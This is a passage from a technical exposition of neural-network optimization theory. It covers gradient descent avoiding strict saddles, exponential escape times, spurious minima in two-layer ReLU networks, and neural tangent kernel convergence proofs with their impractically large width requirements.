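Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that the same thing happens in general. If the loss is twice continuously differentiable and β-smooth, η is below 1/β, and the starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, then gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. The proof treats each step as a map, g(w) = w − η∇F(w), and goes as follows.

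1. Near the saddle, g multiplies a displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. For a negative λ this factor is above 1, so the displacement grows.
2. By the stable manifold theorem, a result about dynamical systems, all points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a smooth surface with one dimension for each eigenvalue that isn't negative. At least one eigenvalue is negative, so this surface has fewer dimensions than the space of weights and therefore zero volume.
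3. A run that converges to the saddle from far away must be on the surface from some step T onwards, so its start belongs to the set that T steps of g carry onto the surface. When η is below 1/β, g has a smooth inverse, and this set also has zero volume.
4. T can be any whole number, but a countable collection of sets with zero volume still has zero volume.

The third step of the argument needs the limit on the step size. On the loss ½βw², for example, a step size of exactly 1/β sends every starting point to the same place, and a map that collapses whole regions like this could put many starting points on the surface at once.

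If all saddles are strict and the weights converge, they converge to a local minimum with probability one. For linear networks with one hidden layer, that minimum is global by Kawaguchi's theorem. However, the convergence result assumes that the loss is β-smooth everywhere, and even the two-weight loss isn't. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to losses that are smooth on a region gradient descent never leaves, and also allows saddles that form a continuous set. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raises the limit on η to 2/β under an extra condition, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers other methods, including coordinate descent and mirror descent. Similar measure-zero arguments now appear in theorems about transformers.

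The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose losses have kinks, or non-strict saddles. For the three-weight loss, a direct calculation shows that gradient flow changes the squares of all three weights at the same rate, so the differences between the squares never change. The flow can therefore reach the origin only if all three weights start with exactly the same absolute value, which has probability zero.

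### Probability one, but after how long?

These results don't limit how long an escape takes. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, s needs about 48 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1, and about 145 steps from one millionth. Starting ten times closer to the bad line adds about 24 steps. If the weights start from a Gaussian of variance 1, s is within a millionth of zero less than once in a million draws, so a single strict saddle causes only a brief delay.

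A sequence of saddles can delay gradient descent far more than a single one. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a smooth function of d weights on which gradient descent passes d saddles before reaching a minimum. Near one saddle the loss behaves like −b·x₁² + a·x₂², so gradient descent escapes along x₁. While x₁ grows, each step of size η multiplies x₂ by 1 − 2ηa. At the next saddle gradient descent must escape along x₂, which now grows by a factor of only 1 + 2ηb per step. Counting from the start, gradient descent takes at least (a + b)/b times as long to leave this saddle as it took to leave the previous one.

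In the construction, a is 2.72 and b is 1, so each saddle multiplies the time by about 3.7. The proof gives a lower bound of 136,000 steps for d = 10 and 69 billion for d = 20. The bound holds for starting points drawn uniformly from a cube and, with high probability, for Gaussian ones. The function is artificial, with its saddles in a row and its minima outside the region where training starts. Du and colleagues expect that a similar construction would work with minima inside that region, but they do not prove it. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example with only two weights.

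Deep linear networks can train slowly even without such a construction. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks with L layers of width 1, for example with the loss ½(w₁w₂⋯w_L + 1)². At this width, Xavier scaling gives the weights variance 1. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, which shrinks exponentially with depth because the average absolute value of a Gaussian weight is about 0.8. A typical product of 50 such weights is about 10⁻¹⁴. Shamir proved that, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in L, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L to get near the lowest loss.

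Starting all the weights near 1 doesn't help if the target is −1. The product then has to change sign, so the weights all fall together until the product is tiny, and progress almost stops until one of them crosses zero. Shamir also proved that the run eventually finishes, after a number of steps roughly exponential in L. This loss has no poor local minima, so their absence doesn't guarantee fast training.

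Wider networks avoid exponential slowness in some settings but not others. Shamir also trained networks of 25 × 25 matrices with the target −I, the negative of the identity matrix, at depths 2 to 8, with 50 runs per setting. Each run stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. The number of steps still grew exponentially with depth under Xavier scaling and when the weights started very close to the identity matrix, but not when they started near it with more randomness. Training under Xavier scaling is probably slow because a long product of such random matrices keeps most signals at a reasonable size but shrinks its weakest direction by a factor of about nine per layer. In further experiments with other objectives, Shamir found that exponential slowness is not particularly common, because a matrix can usually go around the flat region that a single number has to cross.

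### What noise adds

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, proved a time bound for a version of SGD that adds a random vector of length 1 to the mini-batch gradient at each step, so that there is noise in every direction. Their theorem assumes a quantitative form of strictness, in which every point has at least one of the following: a gradient above a fixed size, a Hessian eigenvalue below a fixed negative number, or a nearby local minimum with a bowl-shaped region around it.

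The proof shows that where the gradient is large, a single step lowers the expected loss by at least an amount of order η². Near a saddle, the noise pushes the weights slightly downhill and the gradient amplifies this movement, so the expected loss falls by an amount of order η within about 1/η steps. Near a local minimum, SGD stays close for a long time with high probability. SGD therefore needs about 1/η² steps to come within about √η of some local minimum, apart from factors that depend polynomially on the number of weights and other constants.

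On the function constructed by Du and colleagues, gradient descent with occasional random perturbations spends about the same time at every saddle and reaches a minimum in polynomial time. In their simulations with 5 and 10 weights, it was faster than plain gradient descent in every case. The general bound for this method depends on the number of weights only through the fourth power of a logarithm, a much weaker dependence than in Ge and colleagues' theorem.

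Ordinary SGD's only noise comes from sampling examples, and this noise may not point in a useful direction. It can fail, for example, in the network f(x) = v·w·x with the two training examples used earlier. Whichever example SGD draws, the step multiplies v + w by some number, so a run that starts with v = −w stays on that line forever. Lee and colleagues remark that such proofs need noise with variance in every direction, which sampling often doesn't provide, so one generally has to add noise. Du and colleagues expect that plain SGD also needs exponential time in the worst case. Noise that gets a run past a saddle is much less effective at a poor local minimum, where the run has to climb to escape and the waiting time can grow exponentially as the noise shrinks.

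### Time bounds for deep linear networks

Matrix factorisation means choosing matrices W₁ to W_L whose product equals a given target matrix. It is the same as training a deep linear network on uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. For two matrices, researchers had proved by 2021 that gradient descent with a constant step size converges from a random start in polynomial time. For deeper products, earlier proofs needed special starts or very wide layers.

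Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved a polynomial time bound for four square matrices with small Gaussian starting weights in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*. They assume that all singular values of the target are equal, so it is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a number. They also add a penalty that keeps neighbouring layers balanced (matched in size). Gradient descent succeeds with high probability with complex weights, but with real weights the guarantee holds for only about half of the starts.

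The other half can fail for the same reason as the three-weight example. Suppose four single weights have the same size, a negative product and a positive target. Gradient flow shrinks them together towards zero, and none crosses it. For balanced real matrices, the sign of the determinant plays the same role, and it is opposite to the target's in half of all starts. Complex numbers avoid this problem because they can move around zero. Without the penalty, a real network is usually not exactly balanced, so one weight can cross zero first, as in Shamir's example, though perhaps only after a very long time.

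The theory of deep linear networks is less developed for SGD itself. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (October 2026), Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues proved that SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges with probability one to the set of stationary points. They show that SGD's path follows gradient flow more and more closely as the steps shrink. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the weights stay bounded, which many earlier analyses assumed.

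The weights stay bounded because the loss includes a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, taken to a power of at least L. Ordinary weight decay uses the power 1, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the case without any penalty is still open. The set of stationary points includes the saddles, and the theorem gives no convergence rate. Lugosi and Nualart (2024), in *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent*, prove convergence to a global minimum with high probability, but for a continuous-time model of SGD and from a special start. The first layer starts at zero, all other weights start positive, and those of the output layer start large. Nobody seems to have proved a time bound for plain SGD from an ordinary random start with more than two layers.

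Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can still have flat regions around saddle points, even though every layer starts close to the identity. *Training (very) deep ResNets* (Peyré, 2026) analyses a linear version whose loss reduces to a function of one complex number z. Each of the L layers multiplies its input by 1 + z/L, so the whole network multiplies it by (1 + z/L)^L. The loss has no poor local minima, but it has a saddle at z = −L, where every layer outputs zero. At depth 8, eight global minima surround the saddle at −8.

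This saddle becomes flatter with depth because the output near it is proportional to the L-th power of the distance from it. Halfway between the saddle and the usual start at z = 0, the network multiplies its input by 0.5^L, which is 0.004 at depth 8 and about 10⁻³⁰ at depth 100. A run that starts near z = 0 is far from this region, so the saddle affects it only if training moves towards the saddle.

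### Spurious minima with ReLU

Kawaguchi's guarantee no longer holds once the ReLU is put back. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested a case that should be favourable. The inputs are Gaussian, and the targets come from a "teacher" network that adds up k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. A "student" network of the same form tries to match the teacher. It has m neurons, with m at least k, so it can reach a loss of zero. Gradient descent works on the exact population loss, so there is no sampling noise or shortage of data.

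For every k up to 20 and every m from k to 20, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts, with Xavier scaling and η = 0.1, until the gradient was almost zero. They used exact arithmetic to check whether the runs with a loss clearly above zero had ended at a true local minimum. The check uses the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and a bound on the third derivatives to show that the loss on a tiny sphere around the end point is higher than at its centre, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a spurious minimum, which is a local minimum that isn't global.

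| Teacher neurons k | m = k | m = k + 1 | m = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not run |
| 20 | 94% | not run | not run |

With fewer than six neurons, every run found a global minimum. Two extra neurons were enough for every run to find one across the tested range. But with only one extra neuron, the share of runs that failed rose so quickly with k that larger teachers may well need more than two.

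The spurious minima have fairly low loss, averaging 0.025 at k = 6 and 0.033 at k = 20, which is about 2.5% and 1% of the loss of a network that always outputs the average target. Whether they count as near-global depends on the margin allowed. At k = 6, five student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and lean slightly towards the sixth teacher neuron, while the last student neuron points away from it. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds the same structure in high dimensions, where the local minima fall into families by how many student neurons point the wrong way, each with its own loss.

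Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain part of the benefit of extra neurons. Splitting a neuron at a spurious minimum into two parallel neurons that add up to the original turns the minimum into a saddle point from which the loss can decrease. This requires a condition on the lengths of the weight vectors, which they checked numerically. But extra neurons also prevent the standard proofs of fast convergence from applying. With m = k the loss is bowl-shaped around every global minimum, but with even one extra neuron it isn't convex there and the PL inequality fails.

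Over-parameterisation doesn't always remove spurious minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for a related loss with two-dimensional features and positive output weights, a spurious minimum survives any number of extra neurons. In this setting, a neuron can split into parallel copies without creating a descent path. Adding skip connections, which carry the input past the ReLU neurons, removes such minima.

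Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that a class of heavily over-parameterised deep networks with piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, has no bad local valleys. From any starting weights, some path leads to the lowest loss without the loss increasing along the way, but gradient descent may be unable to follow it. The dead neuron in the two-weight ReLU network has such a path when v is positive, because raising w past zero lowers the loss, but gradient descent does not move because the gradient is zero.

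## Very wide ReLU networks trained close to their random start

Nguyen's theorem guarantees that a path to the lowest loss exists, but not that gradient descent follows it. Several groups have proved that gradient descent does reach the lowest loss if the network is wide enough. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two-layer networks and full-batch descent. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extends the result to any depth and to SGD, and *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduces the required width.

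In all three proofs the weights barely move. Each output depends on so many weights that tiny changes to all of them are enough to fit the data, and for changes this small the network is almost a linear function of its weights.

### The errors follow a linear equation

Du and colleagues study the network

f(x) = (1/√m) × [a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x)]

Each weight vector w starts as a standard Gaussian draw. Each output weight a is +1 or −1 with equal probability and stays fixed, so training changes only the first layer. The inputs have length 1, and the loss F is half the sum of the squared errors. Let r be the list of the n errors, output minus target.

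Under gradient flow, example k pushes the weights by −r_k times the gradient of the network's output on that example. This push changes the output on example i in proportion to the inner product of the two output gradients. Adding up the pushes from all examples gives

dr/dt = −H r,  where H_ik = ∇f(x_i)·∇f(x_k)

H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an n × n matrix. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the name in 2018 and showed that, for smooth activations, H stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. In the two-layer ReLU network, H_ik is x_i·x_k times the share of neurons that are active (have a positive weighted sum) on both inputs.

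The equation for r is exact at any width. If H were constant and all its eigenvalues were positive, every error would shrink exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue. The proof has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of H starts well above zero and stays there.

As the width goes to infinity, the share of active neurons becomes a probability. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the resulting matrix, H∞, in closed form. The entry for two inputs at an angle θ is cos θ × (π − θ)/(2π), so every diagonal entry is ½. With two training examples, the eigenvalues are ½ plus and minus the off-diagonal entry. For angles up to 90 degrees, the smaller eigenvalue, λ₀, determines how fast the difference between the two errors shrinks.

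| Angle between the inputs | λ₀ | Time for the difference to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 20 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 243 |

Nearly identical inputs with different targets are slow to fit, because almost every neuron that responds to one also responds to the other. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive for any number of examples, as long as no two inputs are parallel. The earlier two-weight example violates this condition because its inputs, 1 and 2, lie on the same line, so no weights can fit some pairs of targets. In a set of photographs, parallel inputs would be the same picture at two brightness levels.

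### Why the kernel starts well and stays close

At the start, H is an average over m independent random neurons, so it is close to H∞. Du and colleagues show that a width of order n²/λ₀², times a logarithmic factor, makes the smallest eigenvalue of H at least ¾λ₀ with high probability. Independence is essential because if all neurons started with the same weights, the rank of H could not exceed the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 examples, most combinations of errors would then not shrink.

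H changes only when a neuron switches on or off for some input. The weighted sum w·x starts as a standard Gaussian number. If w moves by at most R, the neuron can switch only if this number starts between −R and R, which has probability at most 0.8R. With R = 0.01, on average fewer than 1% of the neurons can switch for a given input. The random start therefore helps a second time, by keeping too many neurons from starting near the switching point. Du and colleagues then add up the possible changes in all n² entries of H. Leaving aside the failure probability, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if R is below a small constant times λ₀/n².

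The remaining step is to bound how far each neuron moves. As long as the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ₀/2, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). Because of the factor 1/√m in the network, each neuron's speed is at most √(n/m) × ‖r‖. Integrating over time bounds its total movement by 2√n × ‖r(0)‖/(√m λ₀). The random signs of the output weights make the neurons' initial contributions to the output largely cancel, so each starting error is of order 1 at any width. Then ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, and each neuron moves by at most about n/(√m λ₀).

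The argument looks circular, since the errors shrink only while the weights stay close and the weights stay close only while the errors shrink. A proof by contradiction resolves this. Suppose some neuron eventually moves further than R, and consider the first moment when this happens. Up to that moment the errors were shrinking at the stated rate, so no neuron can have moved further than n/(√m λ₀). If that distance is below R, the moment never comes. The condition is

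n/(√m λ₀) < λ₀/n², or m > n⁶/λ₀⁴

apart from constants and a factor 1/δ³, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The sixth power of n comes largely from the crude way of adding up n² entries. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof short, and expected sharper ones to lower the exponent.

### From the kernel to geometric decay

The gradient of F is the sum of r_i∇f(x_i) over all examples. Its squared length is therefore a double sum over pairs of examples, in which the inner products are the entries of H:

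‖∇F‖² = r·(Hr) ≥ (λ₀/2) ‖r‖² = λ₀F

The last step uses F = ½‖r‖². The result is the PL inequality with constant λ₀, and it holds everywhere within distance R of the start. In that region the gradient can be zero only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddles or poor local minima.

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇F‖², so dF/dt ≤ −λ₀F and F(t) ≤ e^(−λ₀t) F(0). For finite steps on a β-smooth loss, the descent inequality without noise gives

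F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ F(wₜ) − (η/2) ‖∇F(wₜ)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2) F(wₜ)

for any η up to 1/β. Each step multiplies the loss by at most the same factor below 1, so reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about as many steps as reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001. The guarantee of Ghadimi and Lan, which does without the PL inequality, is much weaker. The ReLU loss isn't β-smooth, so Du and colleagues bound the effect of the few switching neurons separately. They reach the same factor, 1 − ηλ₀/2, for η up to a constant times λ₀/n².

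SGD needs one more observation. With mini-batches of one example, the gradient estimate is n·r_i∇f(x_i) for a random i. Since ‖∇f(x_i)‖² is a diagonal entry of H and at most 1, the average squared length of the estimate is at most 2nF. The noise therefore fades as the loss falls, unlike the fixed noise level σ² in the general theory. For a β-smooth loss, the descent inequality becomes

E F(wₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηλ₀ + βnη²) F(wₜ)

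which is at most (1 − ηλ₀/2) F(wₜ) if η is at most λ₀/(2βn). Thanks to interpolation, SGD can then reach zero loss with a constant step size.

Even when the expected loss is bounded, an unlucky run of mini-batches could carry the weights out of the region where the PL inequality holds. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that this is unlikely, because the logarithm of the loss stays close to its expected decline with high probability over both the random start and the choice of mini-batches.

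The PL inequality fails in the teacher–student setting of Safran and colleagues when the student has even one more neuron than the teacher. This doesn't contradict the guarantees for very wide networks, because the width they require grows with the number of training examples n, and Safran and colleagues study the population loss, which corresponds to infinitely many examples.

### Deep networks and SGD

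Allen-Zhu and colleagues initialize the hidden layers with He scaling and train only those layers, leaving the input and output layers at their random values. They assume that any two inputs, scaled to length 1, are at least a distance φ apart. The main difficulty is depth. A ReLU layer can stretch some signals by a factor of about 2, so a naive bound for 18 layers would allow a factor of 2¹⁸, or 262,144. They prove that, with random weights, a stack of L layers stretches signals by a factor that grows only like √L, and that two inputs that start a distance φ apart stay roughly that far apart in every layer.

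The trained weights depend on the random start, so the usual probability arguments don't apply to them directly. The proof instead shows that, with high probability, at every point in a small ball around the start only a small share of neurons have switched, and the squared gradient is at least a constant times F × φm/n² for a network with one output. This bound is again a PL inequality. A further theorem replaces β-smoothness with "semi-smoothness", which adds a term for the switching neurons that becomes unimportant as the width grows.

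The ball around the random start is small, but moving within it can change the network's outputs completely. Each weight typically starts at a size of 1/√m, and small coordinated changes to m of them add up to a large change in the outputs.

The result also covers losses other than squared loss, including cross-entropy, for which full-batch gradient descent classifies every training example correctly after a number of steps polynomial in n, L and 1/φ. Versions for convolutional and simple residual networks need similar polynomial widths.

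Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved a related theorem for smooth activations, with every layer trained by full-batch descent, in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. Smooth activations avoid the problem of neurons switching on and off, and they reduce the required width's dependence on n to n⁴. For plain networks, the required width grows exponentially with the depth L. For residual networks it grows only like L², provided that each layer's correction is scaled down by the depth. Both widths also depend on the smallest eigenvalue of a deep kernel, raised to the power −4. Allen-Zhu and colleagues object that the paper proves only that this eigenvalue is positive, so it might be tiny for large n or L.

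### The widths the theorems require

The table lists the ReLU theorems in a comparable form, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of outputs. Here b is the mini-batch size. The last column evaluates the factors in n and b for CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 images and b = 128. It leaves out the factors in L and φ, which only make the widths larger.

| Theorem | Method | Required width m | Size at n = 50,000 |
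|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, two layers | Full-batch | n¹⁴/φ⁴ | 6 × 10⁶⁵ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, L layers | Full-batch | n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, L layers | SGD | b·n²⁴L¹²/φ⁸ | 8 × 10¹¹⁴ |
| Zou and Gu, L layers | Full-batch | n⁸L¹²/φ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Zou and Gu, L layers | SGD | n¹⁷L¹²/(b⁴φ⁸) | 3 × 10⁷¹ |
| Zou and Gu, two layers | SGD | n¹¹/(bφ⁵) | 4 × 10⁴⁹ |

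The entry for Du and colleagues is their n⁶/λ₀⁴ with λ₀ replaced by a lower bound, a small constant times φ/n². Real data could have a larger λ₀, so this entry is a worst case.

The widest layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels. Even the mildest width requirement for deep networks is 4 × 10³⁷, and a single layer of that width would have about 10⁷⁵ weights. For 18 layers, L¹² adds a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the two most similar images were a distance of 0.1 apart, 1/φ⁴ would add a factor of 10,000 and 1/φ⁸ a factor of 100 million. Even if the unknown constants changed these numbers by a few orders of magnitude, the required widths would still far exceed ResNet-18's.

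The step counts in these bounds are also far larger than in practice. Zou and Gu's bound for full-batch descent grows like n²L²/φ, which is about 8 × 10¹¹ steps, ignoring φ. Their bound for SGD grows like n⁵/(bφ²), or about 2 × 10²¹ steps, again ignoring φ. The ResNet-18 run of Geiping and colleagues took 117,000 steps.

For full-batch descent, Zou and Gu's width is smaller than that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues by a factor of n¹⁶, leaving φ aside. Part of this gain comes from a better estimate of how far the weights travel. The idea is simplest for gradient flow. If ‖∇F‖² ≥ μF, then

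d√F/dt = −‖∇F‖²/(2√F) ≤ −(√μ/2) ‖∇F‖

The weights move at speed ‖∇F‖, so the total distance they travel is at most 2√(F(0)/μ), however long training lasts. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had added up upper bounds on the length of each step, which overestimates the distance by a factor of about n²/√φ. The required width grows with the square of the distance, so the better estimate accounts for a factor of about n⁴ in the reduction in width.

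The other n¹² comes from a larger region in which the proof lets the weights move, with a radius of about φ^1.5/n³ instead of φ³/n⁹. Zou and Gu's tighter lower bound on the gradient, which uses all the training examples instead of one, contributes to this. The new estimate of how far the weights move is about n/√(φm), which is below φ^1.5/n³ when m > n⁸/φ⁴.

With SGD, noise increases the bound on the path length to about n^2.5/(φ√(bm)), and the allowed distance shrinks to φ³b^1.5/n⁶. To stay within that distance, Zou and Gu also need a step size billions of times smaller than the one they allow for full-batch descent. These theorems don't show that SGD needs a wider network, because they only give sufficient widths, and nobody has shown that anything close to those widths is necessary.

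### Towards linear width

The exponents in the required width fell quickly, from n³⁰L³⁰ in an early version of the paper by Allen-Zhu and colleagues to n⁸ in work by Zou and Gu within about a year. *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) then showed that the kernel approximates a network well at a width linear in n. It trains a surrogate network in which the pattern of active and inactive neurons stays fixed, then converts it into an ordinary ReLU network. The theorem therefore describes a modified training procedure, since neurons can switch on and off in ordinary SGD. A width of 50,000 would also still be about 100 times that of ResNet-18. One fully connected layer of that size has 2.5 billion weights, compared with 11.2 million in the whole of ResNet-18.

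Another route is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kernel of a finite network of width m then approaches its infinite-width limit like m^(−1/2), compared with the previous rate of m^(−1/6) for deep ReLU networks. At these rates, making the gap ten times smaller takes a network 100 times as wide instead of a million times.

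Their theorem compares a network trained by full-batch descent or SGD with a kernel method that uses the infinite-width kernel. The required width depends on how smooth the target function is. For intermediate smoothness, it is proportional to n^2.5 for full-batch descent and n³ for SGD, multiplied by the number of input coordinates and a factor exponential in depth. For full-batch descent on CIFAR-10, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons per layer without the depth factor. The activation must be bounded, like tanh, which excludes ReLU and GELU. The theorem bounds the population loss after limited training and doesn't claim that the training loss reaches zero.

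### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that width isn't the real cause of this behaviour, which they called lazy training. In lazy training, the loss falls a long way while the gradients of the outputs hardly change, so the model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. Multiplying the output by a large number α can make almost any model lazy, provided the output starts at zero.

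A single neuron with a positive input shows how scaling up the output reduces the change needed in the weights. Let the model be α(vw − 0.5), with starting weights w = 1 and v = 0.5, so the output starts at zero. There is one training example, with input 1 and target 2. With α = 1, the product vw has to grow from 0.5 to 2.5. With α = 100, it only has to reach 0.52. Gradient flow keeps w² − v² constant, which together with the final value of vw determines the final weights. The kernel is α²(v² + w²).

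| α | Final w | Final v | Growth of the kernel | Laziness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.47 | 304% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 27% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.008 | 0.516 | 2.6% | 0.016 |

The last column is the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. It multiplies the distance between the initial output and the target by the size of the model's second derivative, and divides by the square of the size of its first derivative. Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the output of a two-layer network is a sum over m neurons divided by √m. With this scaling the ratio shrinks like 1/√m, so training is lazy when the network is very wide. If the sum is divided by m instead, the neurons keep moving at any width, and a different theory applies.

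The guarantee also depends on having enough weights. Chizat and colleagues proved that a lazy model with too few weights to fit everything still converges, but in general only to a local minimum, because better weights may be too far away for lazy training to reach. In an experiment where a 50-neuron student network learned from a 3-neuron teacher, SGD on the population loss got stuck at a high loss when the starting weights were large enough to make training lazy, but reached a low loss from small starting weights. Lazy training would therefore not guarantee a near-global minimum for a language model such as Pythia.

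### Are real networks lazy?

Chizat and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with seven times the usual number of channels and a VGG-11 with eight times. They trained each network normally and then with α = 10⁷. In the runs with α = 10⁷, every neuron was active on exactly the same inputs after training as before, a sign that training was fully lazy.

| Network | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy | Training accuracy, normal | Test accuracy, normal |
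|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 7× wider | 55.0% | 56.7% | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, 8× wider | 61.0% | 61.7% | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The test accuracies show that normal training learns something that lazy training doesn't. A linear method based on fixed random features also scores well above both lazy networks, at 84.2%. The training accuracies are stronger evidence against the theorems as an explanation of why SGD succeeds. The lazy networks have far more weights than examples, so a perfect fit should exist, but they were still far from it when training stopped.

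A positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees that the errors eventually vanish, but this can take impractically long. The step size can't exceed about 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the kernel, so the number of steps grows with the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) trained a linearised convolutional network that averages over all image positions before its output, as ResNet-18 does. After more than 10 million steps, its best training accuracy was still below 90%, and its test accuracy was about 70%. They attribute this to the averaging, which multiplies the ratio by the number of pixels, 1,024 for CIFAR-10.

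Normal networks therefore fit the data much faster than the linear approximation used in the proofs. The speedup must involve changes in the kernel, which the proofs are designed to keep small. Architecture also matters, since Chizat and colleagues cite a linearised network, designed to avoid this slowness, that reached 77.4% test accuracy.

The comparison is closer for other architectures. Lee and colleagues compared networks of ordinary size with the exact kernels of their infinite-width versions, using small constant steps and no weight decay. For fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 neurons, the kernels did better on test images, even when the networks used larger steps or weight decay. Only averaging the outputs of several networks closed the gap, which suggests that the finite networks did worse mainly because of the randomness of their starts. Kernels also beat convolutional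 networks without the averaging step, until weight decay and early stopping together added 10 to 15 percentage points to the networks' accuracy. With the averaging step, the ordinary networks won, although special preprocessing of the images brought the kernel to within 1 to 2 points of their accuracy.

These results are all on test data, and a network may match its kernel's accuracy without behaving like it during training. But they suggest that the kernel picture fits plain fully connected networks much better than it fits the architectures people use on images.

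Two common settings also break the correspondence with the kernel method at any practical width. Above a critical step size, a wide network moves away from its starting weights to a flatter region. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the kernel method's usual regularisation pulls them towards their starting values. Geiping and colleagues used weight decay in their ResNet-18 run, so widening that network would not by itself make the theorems apply.

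Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, compared two classic convolutional networks, LeNet and AlexNet, with their kernels at the networks' actual widths. The networks behaved quite differently from their kernels, but widening the layers reduced the difference, as the theory predicts.

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested practical advice derived from the theory. If a network were nearly linear in its weights, a second-order optimiser, which uses curvature as well as slope, should converge very fast. It did not do so on architectures of realistic width, because they were too far from linear. The kernel theory also predicts that wider networks forget less when they learn one task after another, but fully trained networks of practical width did not show this benefit.

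### What the theorems were for

Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use. They wanted to give the first proof of polynomial running time for deep ReLU networks, and chose simple arguments over small exponents. They say most of the size comes from handling the worst case of switching ReLUs, and that they know several ways to improve the exponents, though these would make the proof longer. Earlier theorems for deep networks had needed either infinite width or a width exponential in depth, with training that in effect changed only the last layer.

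The result is strong as a proof of possibility because it applies to every dataset with distinct inputs, whatever the labels. SGD can therefore fit even randomly assigned labels in polynomial time. The hardness theorems of Froese and Hertrich assume fewer hidden neurons than examples. The convergence theorems show that, with enough neurons, SGD itself avoids this difficulty, not only an algorithm that constructs the weights directly.

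Because the theorems hold equally well for random labels, they can't on their own show anything about performance on new examples. Microsoft Research presented the result as one about fitting the training data, and the accompanying theory of test accuracy covered only networks with fewer than four layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also point to their later work on three-layer residual networks, which learn functions that no kernel method can learn as efficiently. Both they and Chizat and colleagues hold that the best networks do more than their kernels.

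Allen-Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence that their description of the loss also holds outside the region covered by the proof, where training often takes the weights. They trained VGG-19, ResNet-32 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary settings, and plotted the loss around the weights at several points between the 5th and 160th pass over the data. In every plot, moving against the gradient lowered the loss substantially, without any need to search for directions of negative curvature. However, each plot covers only two directions out of millions, the gradient and the most negatively curved direction. The plots also come from successful runs, so they can't show how often a run from another random start would end up somewhere worse.

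## Two-layer networks with infinitely many neurons

The theorems for very wide networks divide the sum of the neurons' contributions by √m, which lets the neurons stay close to their starting weights. Dividing by m instead makes the network an average of its neurons:

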